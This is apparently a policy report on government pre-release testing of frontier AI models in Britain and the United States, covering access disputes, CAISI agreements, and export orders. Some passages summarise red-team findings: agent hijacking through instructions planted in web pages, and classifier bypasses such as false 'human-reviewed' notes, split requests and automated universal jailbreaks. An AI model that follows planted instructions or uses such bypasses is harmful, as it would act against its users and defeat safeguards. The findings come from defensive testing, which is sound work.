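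### Access between allied governments

Narayan, the AI minister, got the policy reversed by lobbying privately, according to the Telegraph report that Butcher relays. Downing Street had also asked for an exemption from the American export order in June, when a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Washington later lifted the controls, but not just for Britain. AISI had spent three years building trust with the companies, and by the autumn it also needed the agreement of the American government, which had made it no promises.

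The United States arguably loses by shutting allies out. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written before the September dispute, argued that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence base and does nothing to prepare America for a global crisis caused by AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI, which Washington was asking to wait until CAISI finished testing, has more overall capacity than CAISI.

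Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects similar disputes in future. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes testing American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". American officials did give way in October, which counts against the strongest version of this view, but they can make the same request again for the next model.

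### What Britain could do without a law

Britain's easiest option is to ask again, which worked in October. But the developer has no deadline to respond, and a request that takes 40 days to succeed is too slow for tests that must finish before a launch.

AISI could also test Fable 5.1, which uses the same model as Mythos 5.1. This would show how well the public version's safeguards hold, which matters more to most people than what a restricted version can do. But it would reveal less about the model's abilities, because Fable 5.1's refusals would hide some of what Mythos 5.1 can do. The tests would also come after the release.

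Relying on American results would be quicker. Several other national institutes and some American evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, so British staff could follow how a test was run, but they could not rerun it without the model. The United States would also decide which results to pass on, soon after it had asked the companies to make Britain wait. Sharing an American result would also provide only one set of evidence, whereas the joint tests of 2024 produced two.

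The European Union's experience suggests that governments can also fall back on an older model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1. Tests on an older model can help an agency build its methods and understand the general threat. But if Anthropic's own figures are roughly right, such tests are a poor guide to the newer model, because the rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations fell by more than half between the two versions.

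Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They propose that it do more research on technical problems, such as tracing what AI agents do, and help British testing firms become trusted suppliers. This is a sensible precaution for the institute, but ministers wanted access so they could learn what the next model can do, and neither measure would give them that information.

### The argument over a legal duty

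Ministers were under pressure to legislate before Anthropic's refusal. Narayan had declined to rule out legislation in his July evidence to Parliament, and on 3 August he told Sandle of Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. He did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", and he had good reason to think the existing one worked, because he said AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company and that only the United States could match this. Four weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access.

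Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. In November a cross-party committee of MPs also criticised the lack of statutory powers for model access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists it among ten gaps in Britain's protection, along with the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop. It is reasonable that the list goes well beyond testing, because a right to test a model would not by itself let anyone act on a bad result.

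In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October, the day after the news that access had returned, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that Parliament's early factory laws achieved little until Britain appointed its first four inspectors in 1833. The example supports the case for AISI's expertise, but also the case for a statute, since the inspectors had laws to enforce. The legislation then planned did not deal with access. According to the Telegraph, ministers planned to amend a cybersecurity bill to make companies running critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, which would place a duty on the users of AI and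 not on its developers.

By December the government opposed a testing law. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI, in remarks the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that no single country could pass an AI law, as reported in Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). He rejected mandatory independent testing because Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

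Reynolds's warning has some support from Europe. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says developers are reluctant to give models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator, and ENISA waited months for a model that AISI had already tested. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the AI Office's formal demands this autumn. Britain is a smaller market and would have less leverage over them. But the voluntary system had also just failed to protect Britain's access, so it carried much the same risk that Reynolds saw in a law.

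Mythos 5.1 is also an awkward example for supporters of a statute, because a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have covered it. Anthropic was not offering it there. Parliament could attach the duty to the underlying model instead, so that a company wanting to sell Fable 5.1 to British customers had to let AISI test the Mythos version as well. Parliament would then have to define what counts as a test. eWeek asks whether a requirement would cover only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access, which is where the summer's incidents arose. The main penalty for a foreign company that refused would be to keep its product off the British market, which would also harm British customers.

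A British duty would help most against the kind of pressure Washington applied in September, which was a request. A company with a legal obligation in Britain would have had a solid reason to decline it. RUSI similarly thinks shared international standards for access would give developers more political room to resist governments. A British statute would be much weaker against a binding American order like the one in June. A company under both could comply with both only by withdrawing the model from Britain, the outcome Reynolds fears.

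## Testing agreements in the United States: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In September 2026, the American government asked developers to keep new models from AISI until it had tested them. It was relying largely on CAISI, an office of about 30 people in the Commerce Department, for the testing. Like AISI, CAISI depends on developers' consent, and five American companies have agreed to give it their models. Since the spring of 2026, it has had more trouble passing on what it learns than getting access.

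### The terms of the agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what two parties intend to do but is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave CAISI a framework for receiving major new models before and after their public release. CAISI and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and CAISI planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within four months.

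The companies kept supplying models after January 2025, when President Trump ended their legal duty to report safety tests. His administration then renegotiated both agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson saying the two partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The government has not published the changes. It described the agreements as safety research in 2024, but by 2026 it was stressing national security and "the state of international AI competition".

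On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the fullest public description of the terms. Meta is not among the five companies with agreements, although Nick Clegg said in 2024 that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

| Subject | What NIST has disclosed | What remains unpublished |
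|---|---|---|
| Timing | CAISI can test models before and after release | How many days it gets, and whether a launch ever has to wait |
| Choice of model | The 2024 agreements cover "major new models" | Which models count as major, and who picks the checkpoint |
| Safeguards | Developers frequently supply reduced-safeguard models | Whether the agreements require this or developers decide each time |
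| Classified testing | The agreements support it | How often it happens, and with whose models |
| Evaluators | Staff from other agencies may take part | What those agencies may keep or pass on |
| Results | CAISI's findings inform the government and lead to voluntary product improvements | Whether a developer can review or block a public report |

None of the agreements' text appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer that withholds a model is breaking the agreement or using a right it reserved. The developer would face no legal penalty either way, but publishing the agreements would at least let Congress and the press hold it to what it signed.

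Freedom-of-information law may not help much in obtaining CAISI's memoranda. In the autumn of 2026 the White House declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records. The dispute is about the White House programme, but anyone who requests the CAISI memoranda could meet the same resistance.

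CAISI deleted the May announcement from its website a few days later at the White House's request, Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. White House officials told CAISI that the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign.

### Faults in American models

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had not released. This is good evidence that developers hand over models. But NIST has not published a list of the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many took place before a release or how many led a developer to change anything.

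The most detailed public accounts of CAISI's findings on American safeguards are blog posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. CAISI's own statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three paragraphs long and refers readers to those posts for the results.

OpenAI's post describes CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked it after release. The team found two new security flaws. At first the testers thought that OpenAI's other defences made both flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

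The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The account is believable because the company had little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. The account also suggests that access before launch was not enough, since CAISI seems to have found the flaws after customers had started using the product.

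Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers to test on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives more detail on the weaknesses than other public accounts:

- A false note in the text saying that a human had already reviewed it could get a request past the classifier entirely.
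- Testers could break a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless and scatter them through a longer text.
- One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic rebuilt the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.
- An automated system improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked universally.

Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. They could see the classifier's score for each attempt, which showed them whether they were getting closer. They also had internal documents on the design of the safeguards and on weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and in critical periods they were in daily contact with the company. A real attacker would have none of this, so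 the findings are better evidence of where the safeguards could fail than of how easily an outsider would get through.

It is hard to tell how much of this was CAISI's work. The ChatGPT Agent attack is the only finding in the two posts that is clearly CAISI's. Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" for most of the findings without saying which government employed them. OpenAI distinguishes CAISI's work from AISI's, and describes giving AISI much deeper access: models with certain guardrails removed, unreleased safeguards, and the reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. It mentions only early access to the agent for CAISI. CAISI may have had more access, since NIST says that developers often give it models with reduced safeguards.

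### Testing DeepSeek without asking

CAISI has published far more about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with which it has no agreement. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. CAISI can test such a model for as long as it likes, and DeepSeek can't choose the checkpoint or watch the tests.

The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. Its first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.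 With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The 8 percent figure covers one common attack technique, so it does not measure how safe American models are overall. Earlier that month, Anthropic had described government testers defeating its safeguards with universal jailbreaks built for the purpose. The comparison does show that DeepSeek's models failed against attacks that need very little skill.

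CAISI's second report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, appeared on 1 May 2026. DeepSeek's own results had indicated that the model matched American models about two months old, but CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives some of the scores from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
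| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics competition) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI combined its scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to grade exams whose questions differ in difficulty. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

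*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. It then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

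The eight-month figure depends on which tests go into the calculation. The three models score close together on the five science and mathematics tests, and all score at least 90 percent on four of them, which leaves little room to differ. Nearly all of the gap comes from the last three rows of the table. DeepSeek's training data may have included answers to some of the public tests, which would raise its scores on them. That can't fully explain the gap, because CAISI built its cyber benchmark from challenges on a university's platform and DeepSeek did badly there too, although CAISI estimated that score from only part of the test. A real weakness in long, practical tasks would fit the results better.

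To help make the comparison fair, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which the Chinese model did worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. An outside group could repeat the public parts of the evaluation on the same weights, but it could not repeat CAISI's tests of an unreleased American model.

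There is reason for some caution about CAISI's findings, because an office may feel pressure to reach the result its minister wants. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the 2025 report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But CAISI has also published a result that was unwelcome to an administration promoting American AI. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding the year before that DeepSeek's models cost more.

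Open weights let CAISI test a model without its developer's consent, but the companies whose newest models most concern American officials mostly don't release theirs. CAISI could begin testing DeepSeek V4 only once the model was available to everybody, including anyone who wanted to misuse it. CAISI also can't learn from the weights what the training data contained or how DeepSeek uses its models internally.

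### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the news from the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed the week before to set up a voluntary review of new models. Some of these officials' colleagues complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

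The accounts differ on how far the restriction went. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gold reported later in the summer that CAISI had also been told to stay out of interagency meetings. If Gold is right, the restriction did more damage than a halt to publication alone would have, because such meetings are how a testing office gets its findings to the departments that can use them.

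There can be good reasons to keep a test result secret, since a report that explains how a model helped build a weapon, or how testers got past its safeguards, could help malicious people do the same. AISI handles this by leaving out the sensitive parts. A complete halt to publication goes further than secrecy about weapons requires. If the halt also covers Chinese models, it is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's instruction to publish on them.

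The pause was still in place five months later, when the Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. The public also stopped receiving government scores for American models, which CAISI had included in the DeepSeek reports for comparison.

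### Directors and the White House

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would fill in. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

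The turnover matters more for an agency that depends on goodwill than for a regulator. A company has to answer a regulator's legal demand whoever signs it, but a voluntary arrangement rests partly on trust between the people involved. A developer deciding whether to share an unprotected model would want to know who will be in charge when the results come back. The turnover may also make prospective staff hesitate to join. An AI policy expert told Gold that the director's job needed someone technical and politically skilled, with a big enough name to attract specialists.

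In October the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

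The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree that the Commerce Department was losing some of its control.

Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that would embarrass the technology industry. No public evidence shows that it has altered a result, but the worry about burying results is reasonable because Cairncross helped stop the public reports and his office later asked developers to keep models from AISI. Supporters of the move argue that being close to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, because an independent office can't protect anyone if nobody consults it.

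### Staff and money

Published figures for CAISI's annual budget range from $10 million to $15 million, and a loan accounts for most of the difference. Congress allocates $10 million a year. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. The loan adds $5 million in 2026, bringing that year's total to about $15 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to CAISI's annual budget after the loan runs out.

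The comparisons with Britain also agree once the loan is counted. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's funding and says AISI has almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million. AISI also has about three times as many staff as CAISI.

Transformer reports that many regard CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. In the summer, the publication identified Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety, but by August CNN was describing him as a former adviser to the office. An agency of 30 people can't easily replace someone with his experience, particularly when AI companies are competing for the same specialists.

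In June a House committee considered a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its existing duties into law. Some members wanted more, but under a House rule they could not exceed a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors. Developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. The narrower bill would make it harder for a later administration to close CAISI, but developers could still refuse to give CAISI a model.

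OpenAI has also asked policymakers to strengthen CAISI and give it more money. A developer has reason to want a better-funded examiner, because it can argue with a technical office about evidence. In June 2026, the alternative was for political officials to decide what would happen to a model.

### Whose findings the developers credit

According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. On its face, this suggests that the United States was getting much less than Britain from access to American models.

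The system cards may leave out a good part of CAISI's work. A developer can't describe the result of a classified test in a public document. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, which only a government can do properly. CAISI may also spend more of its time measuring what a model can do, which informs officials about a threat but doesn't produce a list of flaws for the developer to fix. Developers also write the cards, so they decide whom to credit.

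Secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole difference. AISI also handles sensitive material and keeps some results private, yet developers credit it with findings that they can describe safely. OpenAI publicised CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so it has no general objection to naming the office. AISI's larger budget and staff, and the deeper access that OpenAI described, are a simpler explanation. The cards are decent evidence that CAISI contributed less to fixing those models' safeguards, but weak evidence about what it told the government in private.

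### What reached the decision-makers

In June 2026, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, issued the export order that forced Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable offline. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its technical abilities. But Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also had only a minor role in the decision that month to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

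Outsiders have not seen what CAISI reported, so they can't tell whether officials ignored a clear finding or had only an ambiguous one. A few days of testing might not have settled whether the safeguards were good enough. Either way, CAISI had the model before the government acted, so a lack of access does not explain why its work had so little influence.

Some officials wanted to give the testing to the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, which already works with CAISI. Others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. CAISI kept a role, and in October Reuters described it as part of the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release. The September request to developers had made AISI wait for American tests to finish, so CAISI's tests could affect when an ally saw a model. By then,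 the public could no longer read the results of CAISI's tests.

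## The American pre-release review of 2026 and the export order on Claude Fable 5

CAISI's tests now feed into a wider review that President Trump set up with Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release and says the review is not a licensing system. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. Developers then had to decide how much to share voluntarily, knowing that the government could also use compulsion.

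### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The review covers only cyber capabilities. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) 60 days to design it. They had to develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

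The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, because the benchmark is classified. The order lets them consult the government about models still under development, but they have to reveal something about the unfinished model to get an answer.

A developer whose model qualifies may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose the partners together. Under the order's text, officials would see a model before the partners do, which could be weeks before the public gets it, though press reports often describe the window as the 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days before launch has not broken any term of the order.

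An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days instead of 30. Trump called off a May signing ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

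The lost time matters most when testers find a fault. Thirty days may be enough to run automated cyber tests, but it leaves less time for the developer to repair the fault and for testers to attack the repaired version. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss risks if the window is too short, if the criteria are too narrow, or if major developers decline to take part.

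Developers are free to decline. The last clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause covers only Section 3. Section 5 preserves every power the law already gives government departments, so the Commerce Department kept its powers over exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights a company could enforce in court.

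### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards, as were the 5.1 versions that followed. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The release should not have surprised the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, American officials, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had also told the government about the release date several times without hearing an objection.

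Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

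The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The AI Daily Brief, summarising Politico's reporting, describes three calls in which officials cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as proof. Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model.

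At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and shut down both models for everyone that evening.

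The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because users only send requests to the model and never receive it.

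### How serious the jailbreak was

The Amazon researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

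If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already buy. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, head of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. The NSA's reported review supported the opposite view, but its reasoning is not public.

*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, objects that Anthropic had advertised the underlying model as exceptionally dangerous and then called a hole in its safeguards trivial. Both statements can be true, because a model may have dangerous abilities behind its safeguards while a particular jailbreak exposes only ordinary ones. Officials would still have needed time to establish that this was such a case, and they allowed about a day.

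The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, which the administration approved. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that this damaged trust and that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

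### From the order to the release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic negotiated. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

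| Date in 2026 | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce issues the export order, and both models go offline | |
| 14–16 June | Technical staff meet officials in Washington, but the talks end without a deal | |
| 24–25 June | Talks continue | Staff learn of the limited launch, and the press reports the White House's request |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for selected American organisations | A small group of partners gets a preview |
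| 30 June | Commerce lifts the export controls | CAISI tests the model during the preview period |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | |
| 7 July | | OpenAI announces the date of the public launch |
| 9 July | | The public launch takes place |

Anthropic got its models back after training a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing reports, so it has no public account to compare with Anthropic's. If CAISI did think that highly of the original safeguards, its technical judgement gave little support to the export order.

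Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred only to "significant progress". Another developer would have learned very little from the letter about how to avoid an order or get one lifted.

OpenAI had more control over its case. The company says it showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before launch, and it then limited the preview at the government's request. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. After a source described the outcome as a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

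The official was right about the executive order. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff that agreeing to the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, The Information reported. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to DW. The company consented, but it did so two weeks after the government took a rival's models off the market.

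### The unpublished framework

The departments finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House had been pressing Meta since June to join the voluntary review.

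Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model must be closed, meaning its developer does not release the weights. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it.

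Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This should reduce the problem testers had with o1 in 2024, when OpenAI gave them a checkpoint that differed from the released model. But testing a nearly finished model leaves the developer less time to act on the findings.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although the executive order defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities. The exclusion spares smaller developers a process designed for large companies, and the government can test open models freely once they are released. But a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more useful for a dangerous open model than for a closed one.

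The White House decided not to publish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so classification alone does not explain the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

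On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would help those companies keep their lead. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the previews, although Forlini reports that some smaller companies attended on 4 August. According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished the day after the letter. The White House later resisted requests for the documents behind it.

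By early December there was no public record of a named model completing the new review or of the NSA's director designating one as covered. Forlini reports that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, but the departments had not yet finished the framework. The White House's September request to keep new models from AISI until American tests were complete implies that officials were testing the autumn's models in some form. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did so under the new framework or under CAISI's existing agreements.

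### Whether a threat produces information

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the idea that voluntary arrangements work because the state could impose something worse. A company cooperates to keep some control over the outcome.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 fits this well. So does Anthropic's conduct on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls, when it promised the government several things:

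- expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- technical staff to work alongside government testers
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
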